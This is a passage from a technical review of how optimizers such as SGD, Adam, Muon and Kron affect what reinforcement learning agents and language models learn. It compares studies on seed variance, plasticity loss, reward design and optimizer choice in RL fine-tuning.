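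This task is a favourable case for the claim because stock data is very noisy and many functions fit it about equally well. Simple linear models did as well as the networks. Some networks also appear not to have finished training. When Cortesi and colleagues continued training one SGD network with a learning rate ten times smaller, its loss kept falling and the curvature of the loss rose from about 29 to 85. Some of the differences between optimizers may therefore reflect where training stopped.

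In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the optimizer affects how useful a model is for new tasks. They trained image classifiers with SGD, Adam and Muon, and small language models with Adam and Muon, using three seeds and separate tuning for each optimizer. Muon's models had the best average performance on blurred or noisy images and on text with typing errors. On four new image tasks, a simple classifier did at least as well with features from Muon's models as with features from the others. The language models trained with Muon also did better on three instruction datasets after fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned all the language models with Adam, so the difference came from the earlier training.

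These experiments compared the optimizers after the same amount of training, not at the same loss. Muon often trains faster, so its models may have learned more by the end, which could explain part of its advantage. Ruan and colleagues address this by proving that, in a simplified one-layer classifier without momentum, Muon has a larger average margin than Adam at every training loss below the starting one.

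The effect on representations is less clear. Ruan and colleagues found that the effective rank of the features, averaged across layers, was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam in a language model, and 6.9 with Muon and 1.9 with Adam in an image model. They link Muon's better transfer to this higher rank. Pascanu and colleagues link Shampoo's reduced forgetting to a lower rank, although Shampoo and Muon take the same step in their simplest forms. The tasks and networks were different, so both findings may be correct, but they don't support a general rule about whether higher or lower rank is better.

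*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) argues that Muon's equal treatment of patterns also has a drawback. SGD tends to learn strong, simple patterns before weaker ones (simplicity bias), whereas Muon learns them all at about the same rate. The paper suggests that in a two-layer transformer, this could lead separate parts of the network to learn related concepts without developing a shared representation. Whether learning patterns at similar rates would help an agent probably depends on the task. Learning weak patterns early might help if the strong pattern is a misleading shortcut, but it would hurt if the weak patterns are noise.

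### Comparing optimizers with random seeds

One objection to this claim is that random seeds also change what a network learns. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from $(0, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$ reaches $(1.6, 1.8)$. The output on the training input is still 5, but on the new input it is −1.1 instead of 0.5. Changing the starting weights can therefore reverse the agent's action, just as changing the optimizer did. To show that the optimizer matters, researchers need to find larger differences between optimizers than between runs of the same optimizer.

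Cortesi and colleagues measured both. The table gives the typical distance between the predictions of two networks with different seeds, in standardised units. The last column is a rough estimate of how much of the squared distance between Adam and Muon networks comes from the optimizer. The estimate assumes that each network's predictions vary independently with the seed around its optimizer's average.

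| Architecture | Two Adam runs | Two Muon runs | One Adam run and one Muon run | Share due to the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (simple network) | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.054 | about 70% |
| CNN (convolutional) | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.058 | about 47% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.069 | about 48% |
| Transformer | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.055 | about 21% |

For the first three architectures, switching between Adam and Muon changed the predictions more than changing the seed did. For transformers, the difference was too small to distinguish from the more variable optimizer's variation between seeds. This weakens the case that the claim applies to language models, which are transformers, although the transformers tested were small and trained on a very different task. The comparison between Adam and SGD on LSTMs also showed no clear effect beyond the variation between seeds.

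Cortesi and colleagues then gave different optimizers the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the networks diverged 1.3 to 7.8 times further than repeated runs of either optimizer alone. The exception was again Adam and Muon on transformers. Across the comparisons, predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but error sizes by less than 0.7%.

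The optimizer can also determine how much the starting weights matter. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on image classifiers trained from starting weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% to 58.6% depending on the starting size, even though every network classified at least 99.5% of its training images correctly. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely reduced this range. With Adam, AdamW or Muon at the same learning rate, accuracy varied by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

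But this difference between SGD and the other optimizers depended on the training settings. When Das and colleagues used a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, the range for SGD fell to 0.3 points. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe removed it and reached 94.2% accuracy. They conclude that the whole training recipe determines how much a network depends on its starting weights, so a result for "SGD" or "Adam" may not hold with other settings.

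In reinforcement learning, the optimizer's effect is harder to separate from the seed's. Cortesi and colleagues could give two optimizers identical data throughout training, but two agents start to collect different experience after their first update. A small difference between optimizers or between seeds could then grow as each agent learns from its own behaviour, so a convincing test needs many runs of each optimizer and a comparison between agents that earn the same return.

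## The claim that the optimizer mainly sets speed and stability

The opposing view is that the reward, the environment and the agent's exploration determine which policy the agent learns, while the optimizer determines how fast it learns that policy and whether training breaks down on the way. Most of the evidence comes from agents that play video games or control simulated robots.

The argument for this claim is that SGD, Adam and Muon all process the same gradient. With exact gradients and shrinking steps, they can settle only at a policy where that gradient is zero. If a task has only one such policy, they all end up there.

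The earlier examples in which optimizers reached different solutions depended on exact ties, and ties may be rarer in games and robot control. Suppose two routes lead to a reward of 1, one in 10 steps and the other in 11. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth 0.904 and 0.895, so the shorter route has the higher return. An entropy bonus also breaks ties. In the bandit where arms A and B both paid 1, SGD ended up choosing A far more often than sign descent did. With the bonus, the single best policy chooses A and B equally often, and both methods would eventually reach it. Neither argument applies to situations the agent never meets in training, because its behaviour there doesn't affect the return.

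### The learning rate often matters more than the optimizer

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al., 2020) compared Adam with RMSProp on five control tasks. The differences were small and neither optimizer was consistently better, but the learning rate had a very strong effect. The paper also warns that adding momentum of 0.9 to RMSProp makes its steps about 10 times larger, because the weights on successive gradients add up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. An experimenter who adds momentum without lowering the learning rate is therefore also testing a larger step.

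*Where Did My Optimum Go?* (Henderson et al., 2018) is an older study that covers more optimizers. It trained agents on five simulated-robot tasks with ten optimizers and learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, using ten random seeds per setting. It used two algorithms, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic, which updates often from short stretches of experience). The table shows the average return over all of training for what appears to be PPO on Reacher, where a jointed arm has to reach a target. A random agent gets −43.

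| Learning rate | Adam | RMSProp | SGD with Nesterov momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −12 | −11 | −24 | −67 |
| 0.0003 | −9 | −9 | −17 | −40 |
| 0.001 | −10 | −10 | −12 | −24 |
| 0.003 | −22 | −41 | −10 | −17 |
| 0.01 | −206 | −559 | −11 | −13 |

The four optimizers score between −9 and −13 at their best learning rates, while Adam's score by itself varies from −9 to −206 across learning rates. A plausible reason Adam works well only in a narrow range of learning rates is that it moves each weight by roughly the learning rate however small the gradient is, whereas SGD's steps shrink with the gradient.

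Not every result in the study fits this pattern. With A2C, well-tuned adaptive methods such as Adam did better than any setting Henderson and colleagues found for SGD with momentum. They describe the adaptive methods as finding better optima. But every run ends after a limited amount of training, so the adaptive methods could also have done better by learning faster.

*ANO* (2025), which introduces an optimizer designed for noisy gradients, gives a cleaner example of a difference in speed. In tests on simulated robots with ten seeds, the new optimizer reached Adam's final return in about 70% as many training steps. Its inventors ran the comparison, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

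### Why moving targets strain an optimizer

Researchers developed most optimizers for supervised learning, where the dataset is fixed. In reinforcement learning, both the data and the training targets can change during training. Many agents train a value network to match a target that includes the network's own estimate, so the target changes as the network does.

The loss that the optimizer works on can change suddenly during training, even though the expected return $J$ stays the same. Deep Q-networks (DQN) compute targets with an older copy of the network and replace that copy at regular intervals, which shifts all the targets at once. PPO switches to a new batch of episodes after every few steps. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) treats training of this kind as a series of separate problems.

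Momentum can point the wrong way after such a change. Suppose the gradient for one weight has been 1 for a long time and suddenly becomes −1. Adam's running average, with the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$, is then $2 \times 0.9^n - 1$ after $n$ steps. It stays positive for six steps, and the weight moves in the wrong direction by about 2.4 times the learning rate. The weight takes 14 steps to return to where it started. PPO often takes 16 steps per batch, so a complete reversal would waste most of the batch. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes switching off momentum during a language model's reinforcement learning because batches differ, but the model's developers did not test this choice against the alternatives.

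Adam's running average of squared gradients causes a different problem. It usually has a decay rate of $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so it reacts about 100 times more slowly than the average of the gradients themselves. If gradients suddenly grow, the numerator of Adam's step grows long before the denominator does.

Ellis and colleagues calculated the effect for a gradient that has been constant for a long time and then becomes $k$ times as large. After $n$ steps at the new size, Adam's step, as a multiple of the learning rate, is

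$$u_n = \frac{\beta_1^n + k(1-\beta_1^n)}{\sqrt{\beta_2^n + k^2(1-\beta_2^n)}}.$$

If the gradient rises from 1 to 10 and stays there, the average gradient on the first step becomes $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$. The average squared gradient becomes $0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 = 1.099$, and its square root is 1.05. The step is therefore $1.9/1.05 \approx 1.8$ times its normal size. It grows to about 5.2 times normal at step 17 and is still 3.1 times normal at step 100. For an extremely large rise, the first step approaches $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.16$ times normal, and later steps reach about 6.6 times normal.

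One remedy is to set $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. The numerator is then a weighted average of old and new gradients, and the denominator is the square root of the average of their squares, with the same weights. The numerator can never be larger in magnitude than the denominator, so the step never exceeds its normal size. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) cites reports that matching the two rates, or bringing them closer, prevents some collapses in reinforcement learning, but it does not claim that equal rates are always best.

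### Resetting Adam's clock

Ellis and colleagues propose a different remedy, Adam-Rel, which takes one line of code. Adam starts its two averages at zero and corrects for this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ counts the steps so far. Late in training these divisors are almost 1, so the correction has almost no effect. Adam-Rel resets $t$ to zero whenever the targets change, but keeps the averages.

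On the first step after a reset, the divisors are 0.1 and 0.001. The numerator becomes 10 times larger and the denominator $1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 32$ times larger, so the step is about 32% of the size Adam would take. The table shows step sizes as multiples of the learning rate.

| Steps since the change | Adam, gradient rises tenfold | Adam-Rel, gradient rises tenfold | Adam-Rel, gradient unchanged |
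|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 5.2 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The reset prevents oversized steps when the gradient rises. When the gradient doesn't rise, the reset makes the steps smaller than usual, and over PPO's 16 steps per batch the effect resembles a learning rate that falls during each batch.

Ellis and colleagues compared Adam-Rel with ordinary Adam and with a full reset that also erases the averages. They trained DQN agents on ten Atari games with ten seeds, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. On a scale where a random player scores 0% and a human 100%, Adam-Rel scored 65.7%, Adam 28.8% and the full reset 23.5%. Erasing the momentum did not improve on ordinary Adam, which suggests that stale momentum was not the main problem.

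With PPO, Adam-Rel beat Adam on 33 of 55 Atari games. The two methods were similar on the games where agents scored lowest, and the gains came where Adam was already doing well. At the 75th percentile of scores, Adam-Rel reached 338% of human performance, compared with 220% for Adam. Setting $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ did not improve on ordinary Adam.

Ellis and colleagues left out two more games, Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, because every method scored zero on them. Montezuma's Revenge is known for sparse rewards, and more stable optimizer steps cannot make up for experience the agent never collects.

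They also tested PPO on Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which agents gather resources and make tools, with eight seeds and a billion steps of play. Adam-Rel again did better than Adam, including on the two hardest achievements, collecting diamonds and eating a plant. The full reset did far worse than either optimizer.

The reason Adam-Rel works is less clear. When agents trained with Adam on Craftax, the size of the gradient rose by only about 29% after each new batch and soon fell again. By the formula above, even a lasting rise of 29% would make Adam's steps at most about 27% too large. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the smaller steps within each batch, a possibility Ellis and colleagues also raise. They tuned the learning rate for each method in the DQN experiment, so a lower constant rate is unlikely to explain the whole gain there.

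### When the network stops learning

An agent can also get stuck because its neural network has become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The agent may have data that show how to improve, but its network barely learns from them, even though a new network of the same design might.

One cause is dormant units. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. If an update pushes a unit's input below zero for every state the agent meets, the unit passes back no gradient, so neither SGD nor Adam gets a signal for reactivating it. *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for research on plasticity, counts a unit as dormant if the ratio of its average activity to its layer's average is below a threshold.

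Growing weights are another cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) connects loss of plasticity to weight growth, which makes each step less effective. For example, when a layer's output is normalised, only the direction of its weights matters. If the weights become 10 times larger, a change of a given size turns them only a tenth as far, and the gradient also becomes 10 times smaller. An SGD step is therefore 100 times less effective, while an Adam step, which does not depend on the gradient's scale, is 10 times less effective. The paper reports that keeping the effective learning rate from falling too far reduces the loss of plasticity, and that raising the rate again can restore useful learning.

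Loss of plasticity differs from both earlier explanations of stuck agents. More data would not revive a dormant unit if its input stayed negative on the new data too, and the task does not have to contain a trap. If every unit in a layer is dormant, it may be that no small change to the weights would help, in which case the network is at a local optimum in the strict sense. But it got there through earlier training, and a new network would not start there.

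The optimizer can contribute to a network's loss of ability to learn. Ellis and colleagues describe work by Clare Lyle and others in which lowering Adam's $\beta_2$ stopped the share of dead units from growing. This fits the explanation that Adam's steps become too large, since a lower $\beta_2$ lets the denominator in its update catch up with larger gradients sooner. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses Adam as a stress test because earlier studies found that networks trained with it can lose their ability to learn on changing tasks.

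Loss of plasticity does not explain every failure. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks and added noise to their observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity, such as resetting parts of the network, made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, but in the most difficult noisy settings, unstable value estimates became the main cause of failure. Combining resets with layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity, worked worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

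### Matrix-based optimizers in deep reinforcement learning

Larger networks seem to make these problems worse. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Atari agents with networks of about 2 to 80 million parameters, mostly using PQN, a simplified relative of DQN. With deeper networks, the gradients shrank, more units went dormant and returns collapsed.

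Replacing the usual optimizer, RAdam (a variant of Adam), with Kron prevented the collapse. Kron approximates the Fisher matrix of the natural gradient. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full matrix would have about 69 billion entries. Kron approximates it with two 512 × 512 matrices, which have about 524,000 entries in total. These matrices let Kron account for some interactions between weights, which Adam can't do.

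Kron also helped on four difficult simulated-robot tasks with two other algorithms, SAC and DDPG. Agents trained with AdamW got worse as their networks grew, while agents trained with Kron improved. These experiments used five seeds and kept the architecture the same, so they are good evidence that the optimizer affects stability. However, the AdamW runs used the same learning rate at every network size, and retuning it might have narrowed the gap.

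Castanyer and colleagues also prevented the collapse by changing the architecture. They added connections that carry the image features directly to every later layer, which gives gradients a shorter path back. Their largest reported gains, a median of 83% for PQN and 31% for PPO across the Atari games, came from combining these connections with Kron, so the optimizer accounts for only part of them. Two such different changes solve the same problem, which suggests that Kron works mainly by keeping the network trainable.

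A higher learning rate also recovered some of the lost performance. In a test of alternative remedies, raising the rate from 0.00025 to 0.003 gave a human-normalised score of 1.36 on Kung Fu Master, compared with 0.98 for the combined method. On Q*bert, it gave only 0.11, compared with 1.09 for the combined method. Most of the Atari tests used three seeds, so results for single games are uncertain.

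The evidence for other matrix-based optimizers is weaker. Castanyer and colleagues could not get strong results from Shampoo despite extensive tuning. *SMAC* (2026) uses Muon to stabilise agents that learn from recorded data before they start to act, but attributes most of its improvement to a change in the training objective.

### One reward, different training settings

If the reward mainly determined what an agent learns, a good reward function should remain good when the training settings change. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for each step on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

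Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions, each consisting of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They ranked the functions by the points that agents scored during training, then changed one setting at a time and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau_b$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a value of 0.11. Ignoring ties, this means that only about 56% of pairs of reward functions kept their order. Changing the discount factor gave values from 0.04 to 0.12, and changing the algorithm, which they tested with only 107 functions, gave values from −0.08 to 0.25.

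In one extreme case, training with the same reward function yielded 232,055 points over 5,000 episodes with the algorithm DDQN, or about 46 per episode, but only 107 points in total with A2C. Repeating the comparison with 30 runs confirmed a large difference.

These results rule out the simplest version of the view, in which the reward determines the outcome whatever the training settings. They fit the version in which training settings determine whether an agent reaches the behaviour the reward favours. The scores are totals over all of training, so an agent that learned the right policy late would rank low. Booth and colleagues did not compare optimizers. They did vary the discount factor, which can change which policy is best.

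Another part of the study supports the view more directly. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward function for this task. Sixteen of the reward functions favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid. The researchers found this using value iteration, a planning method that calculates a near-optimal policy without gradients. One participant's reward function gave 0.3 for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A better optimizer could only have helped an agent learn that behaviour sooner.

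The study also suggests that comparisons of optimizers can be biased. If designers adjust a reward by trial and error while training with Adam, the final reward may suit Adam and put other optimizers at a disadvantage in later tests that use it.

### Equal returns can hide different behaviour

Nearly all of this evidence consists of return measurements, which cannot show whether two optimizers produced different policies with the same score. The Craftax results are more informative because they list what agents achieved. But the agents that collected more diamonds also had higher scores, so they may just have progressed further towards the same policy.

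*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) found that on nearly all of ten Atari games, networks trained with the Kron optimizer had internal representations that were spread more evenly across their dimensions than those of networks trained with RAdam. Adding a loss term that encourages such representations closed much of the performance gap between ordinary optimizers and Kron. The comparison does not show whether agents with equal scores would play differently.

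On Reacher, the best average returns were −9 with Adam and −10 with SGD and momentum. The returns could be this close even if one arm swung towards the target from the left and the other from the right. That difference would matter if someone later put an obstacle on one side.

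## AdamW, SGD and Muon in the reinforcement learning of language models

Most developers use AdamW for every stage of training a language model, including RLVR. In 2026, several groups tested whether reinforcement learning needs it. If the choice of optimizer determines which policy a model learns, AdamW, SGD and Muon should produce models that behave differently even when they earn the same reward. If it mainly affects the speed and stability of training, most differences should fade once each optimizer has a suitable step size and enough time.

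Both Mukherjee and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues penalise the model for drifting from its starting policy. This favours the second claim, because the penalty determines how the model chooses between correct answers that earn the same reward. If a model starts by using one correct method 15 times as often as another, the policy that best balances reward and penalty keeps that ratio, and every optimizer that finds the best policy would reach the same ratio. But these runs last only a few hundred steps, so the optimizer could still affect which policy the model has learned when training stops.

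### Do momentum and adaptive steps help?

AdamW extends SGD with momentum and division by the typical gradient size. Two measurements of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, at training step 50 led Mukherjee and colleagues to suspect that neither addition helps much in RLVR.

The measured similarity between each new gradient and the average of earlier ones was near zero, which could reflect either a shifting landscape or sampling noise. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of heavy noise. It compares the average gradient of the same model with the variation between batches, and reports a lower signal-to-noise ratio in GRPO than in supervised fine-tuning throughout training. Noise alone can explain a low similarity. If the noise's squared size is 100 times the signal's, a new gradient has a similarity of only about 0.04 to Adam's running average,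 even when the objective does not change.

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how much the typical gradient size varied across weights. If it were the same for every weight, Adam's division would only rescale the whole step, and SGD with a higher learning rate could have the same effect. The standard deviation of these sizes was about 22 times larger in supervised fine-tuning than in RLVR.

However, gradients were also smaller overall in RLVR. Dividing every gradient by 22 would divide the standard deviation by 22 but leave Adam's steps almost unchanged, so the relative spread matters more. That spread was wide in a coding run, where AdamW multiplied gradients by about 0.1 to 100 depending on the weight, with most multipliers between 1 and 10.

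### SGD scores about as well as AdamW

The training runs are better evidence than these diagnostics. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 35,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six sets of mathematics and science questions. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with answers limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Model and answer limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
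|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD does not fall behind in the reinforcement learning of language models, although it usually trains transformers poorly in supervised learning. It also saves about 15.7 GB of memory for Qwen3-1.7B because it stores no running averages.

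The small differences in the table are weak evidence that one optimizer is better than another. Two of the six tests come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and have only 30 problems each, so one extra correct answer raises the six-test average by 0.56 points. SGD leads AdamW by only 0.2 points in the first row, and without the two AIME tests AdamW would lead by 60.1 to 58.6. If a model had an even chance of solving each AIME problem, luck on these two tests alone would typically move its six-test average by about 2 points.

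Mukherjee and colleagues also tuned the two optimizers unevenly. They tried five learning rates for SGD on Qwen3-8B, from 0.001 to 10, and found similar rewards at 0.1 and 1 and a crash at 10. They report only one rate for AdamW, $10^{-6}$, and no repeated runs with different seeds. The results support the claim that SGD can work well in RLVR, but they don't show which optimizer is better.

The largest gap in the table is the 47.1 for SGD with momentum, which Mukherjee and colleagues take as evidence that momentum can do harm. Nearly all of that gap comes from AIME. On the 2024 AIME set, the model trained with momentum solved 7 problems with the short token limit and 18 with the long one, while the model trained with plain SGD went from 17 to 19. The momentum model may have written longer solutions and run out of tokens more often. If so, the optimizer changed how the model reasoned more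 than what it could solve. The paper does not report answer lengths, which would test this explanation.

The coding results may also reflect a difference in behaviour. Qwen3-1.7B solved 8.7 percentage points more problems per attempt with SGD than with AdamW, averaged over four tests. With ten attempts per problem, the lead was only 1.6 points. The model trained with SGD therefore solved few additional problems, but it was much more reliable on each attempt. An AdamW learning rate that was too low could produce the same pattern, because the model trained with AdamW would have made less progress by the end of training.

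SGD also came close to AdamW in a longer run, with an average score of 56.5 against 57.1 after 500 steps on tasks that grew harder during training. With PPO instead of GRPO, results were again close for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-1.7B scored 37.4 with SGD and 43.4 with AdamW on AMC, another set of competition problems.

### Why SGD seems to leave 99.99% of the weights unchanged

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared each model's weights before and after training. In Qwen3-8B, AdamW left 91.3% of the weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99% unchanged, so AdamW changed about 870 times as many. SGD with momentum also left 99.99% unchanged, while RMSProp left 86.5%. The difference therefore seems to come from dividing updates by the typical gradient size, as AdamW and RMSProp do.

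These percentages depend heavily on how the computer stores numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.00001. The models use bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight there must move by roughly 0.00006 before its stored value changes. AdamW could move it by about 0.00027 over 270 steps if every step went in the same direction. But if most steps cancelled out, the weight would round back to its starting value.

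With a cutoff like this, a modest difference in how far weights move can produce a huge difference in how many are counted. If the movements followed a bell curve and every weight had the same cutoff, AdamW would need to move weights only 2.3 times as far as SGD to produce the percentages for Qwen3-8B. The real difference is probably larger, because SGD multiplied every gradient by 0.1, while AdamW's multiplier was at least ten times larger for most weights in the coding run.

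Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights to tiny updates combined with rounding. They suggest that AdamW enlarges small updates enough to survive rounding. Their memory estimates include a 32-bit copy of the weights, which could accumulate changes too small to appear in bfloat16. Comparing those copies would show how much of the difference is due to rounding.

The finding is still meaningful despite rounding, because a model that runs in bfloat16 uses its rounded weights. Ignoring changes below the cutoff, the Qwen3-8B model trained with SGD differs from its starting point in roughly 800,000 of its 8 billion weights, yet it scores about as well as the AdamW model. Much of the extra change AdamW makes to the weights may therefore be unnecessary for these tests, though it could still affect the model's answers to other prompts.

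SGD's changes also had a lower effective rank, meaning fewer patterns account for most of each matrix's change. Sparsity partly explains this, because a matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of non-zero entries.

According to Mukherjee and colleagues' summary, *The Path Not Taken* by Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR mostly changes weight matrices outside their strongest patterns and barely changes the strengths of those patterns. This could help a model keep what it learned earlier, if the strongest patterns hold most of that knowledge. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse updates may also help explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training, but they did not test whether models trained with SGD forget less than those trained with AdamW.

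### Muon takes larger steps

The most careful comparison for Muon is *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, in which Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent might have to find an object, clean it and put it somewhere, with up to 50 actions per task. It gets a reward for completing the task and small penalties for invalid actions.

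The study used GRPO and two methods that assign credit to individual actions, GiGPO and GraphGPO. GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state in different episodes. GraphGPO combines the episodes into a graph of states and gives credit for moves that bring the agent closer to the goal.

Ruan and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with five seeds per setting and measured late success, the average success rate over the last 25 of 200 updates. The table compares Muon at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ with AdamW at $10^{-6}$.

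| Training method | Muon's average gain in late success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.110 | −0.034 to 0.254 |
| GiGPO | 0.237 | 0.035 to 0.439 |
| GraphGPO | 0.110 | 0.034 to 0.187 |

In one GiGPO comparison, success late in training was 0.290 with AdamW and 0.546 with Muon. Muon's advantage appeared with all three training methods and was statistically significant in a test that pooled them. Its size is much less certain, especially with GiGPO.

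Ruan and colleagues then found that, with GiGPO, Muon changed the hidden matrices 3.53 times as much per step as AdamW, measured by RMS. They also trained for the full 200 updates with a version of Muon whose steps were close in size to AdamW's.

| Optimizer | Step size relative to AdamW | Late success |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 0.384 |
| Muon | 3.53 | 0.656 |
| Muon with matched steps | 0.80 | 0.255 |

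Muon's advantage disappeared when its steps were about as large as AdamW's, so its update directions were not better at every step size.

The control is limited because each result seems to come from a single run and the matched steps were still 20% smaller than AdamW's. Matching also changed the relative sizes of Muon's steps in different layers. In the standard version, ideal Muon steps are about 2.3 times larger in the attention layers than in one of the other layer types, whereas in the matched version they are equal.

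Larger steps alone did not give AdamW the same benefit. With GiGPO, tripling AdamW's learning rate lowered average late success from 0.345 to 0.282, and individual runs ranged from 0.026 to 0.628. The best run beat the Muon run that scored 0.546, but others failed almost completely. Muon seems to help by making large steps safer, which fits the claim that optimizers mainly affect speed and stability.

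The shape of the updates suggests why. In a GRPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, AdamW put most of each update into a few patterns, whereas Muon spread it almost evenly. These measurements imply that, at equal RMS, AdamW's strongest pattern is about six times as strong as Muon's. Even when Muon's update is 3.53 times larger by RMS, the largest change it can make to a layer's response to any input is only a little over half of AdamW's. This rough calculation combines two different runs, but it shows that which optimizer takes the larger step can depend on how the step is measured.

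### Why every optimizer comparison needs to control for step size

Learning rates are not directly comparable across optimizers. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, SGD's learning rate was 100,000 times AdamW's, yet SGD appears to have changed most weights less. On ALFWorld, Muon's learning rate was 30 times AdamW's, but its steps were only 3.53 times larger.

Besides changing the speed of training, a larger step can move the model further from its starting policy within a fixed budget, make it settle earlier on the answers it happened to sample, or cause a collapse. So if a Muon agent and an AdamW agent behaved differently, an experimenter would need to know whether AdamW with a different learning rate could produce the Muon agent's behaviour.

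A fair comparison therefore requires at least tuning each optimizer separately. Matching the RMS of their updates is a useful further test, although equal changes to the weights can have unequal effects on the policy. A comparison could also match how far the models' answer probabilities have moved from the starting policy. In the GRPO runs on ALFWorld, Muon moved the policy further than AdamW did, even though their gradients stayed similar in size.

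Results with larger models depend a lot on tuning. Ruan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GraphGPO and recorded when it first solved at least 75% of validation tasks.

| Optimizer and learning rate | Late success | Updates to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, $10^{-6}$ | 0.945 | 65 |
| AdamW, $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.940 | 40 |
| Muon, $10^{-5}$ | 0.930 | 60 |
| Muon, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.936 | 30 |

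All four agents ended with nearly the same success rate. Muon at its higher learning rate learned fastest, but tuning AdamW removed most of the gap. The success rate averaged over the whole run was 0.853 for tuned AdamW and 0.856 for Muon.

Muon's clearest success was on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A 0.5-billion-parameter model completed 68.9% of tasks late in training with Muon and 0.8% with AdamW. But the comparison used AdamW only at its standard learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so it doesn't show whether a better rate would have helped the AdamW agent get unstuck.

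### Noisy gradients and Pion

Fan and colleagues got the opposite result with Muon. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, using GRPO and GMPO, a variant that averages token probabilities differently. In all eight combinations of model, problem set and algorithm, accuracy with Muon stayed near zero and often fell below its starting level, while accuracy with AdamW improved.

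One proposed explanation for Muon's problems in reinforcement learning is noise in the gradient. A gradient matrix may have a few strong patterns that reflect how to earn more reward and many weak ones that reflect which answers the model happened to sample. Muon gives all of these patterns about the same strength in its update. Suppose a matrix has one useful pattern of strength 10 and 99 noisy patterns of strength 1. Measured by squared size, noise makes up about half of an SGD step but 99% of a Muon step.

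Fan and colleagues also derived a formula for the signal-to-noise ratio in GRPO. For large groups, the ratio is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem, and it grows with the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers. All else being equal, the ratio is about 25 times lower for a problem the model solves 1% of the time than for one it solves half the time. The derivation assumes that noise in different tokens is unrelated, a strong simplification for text.

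Their alternative to Muon, called Pion, keeps the strong patterns and removes the weak ones. Muon first scales all strengths to lie between 0 and 1, then applies the same polynomial to them five times. Pion replaces that polynomial with two others:

$$f_p(\sigma) = 1.875\sigma - 1.25\sigma^3 + 0.375\sigma^5, \qquad f_s(\sigma) = 2.5\sigma^3 - 1.5\sigma^5.$$

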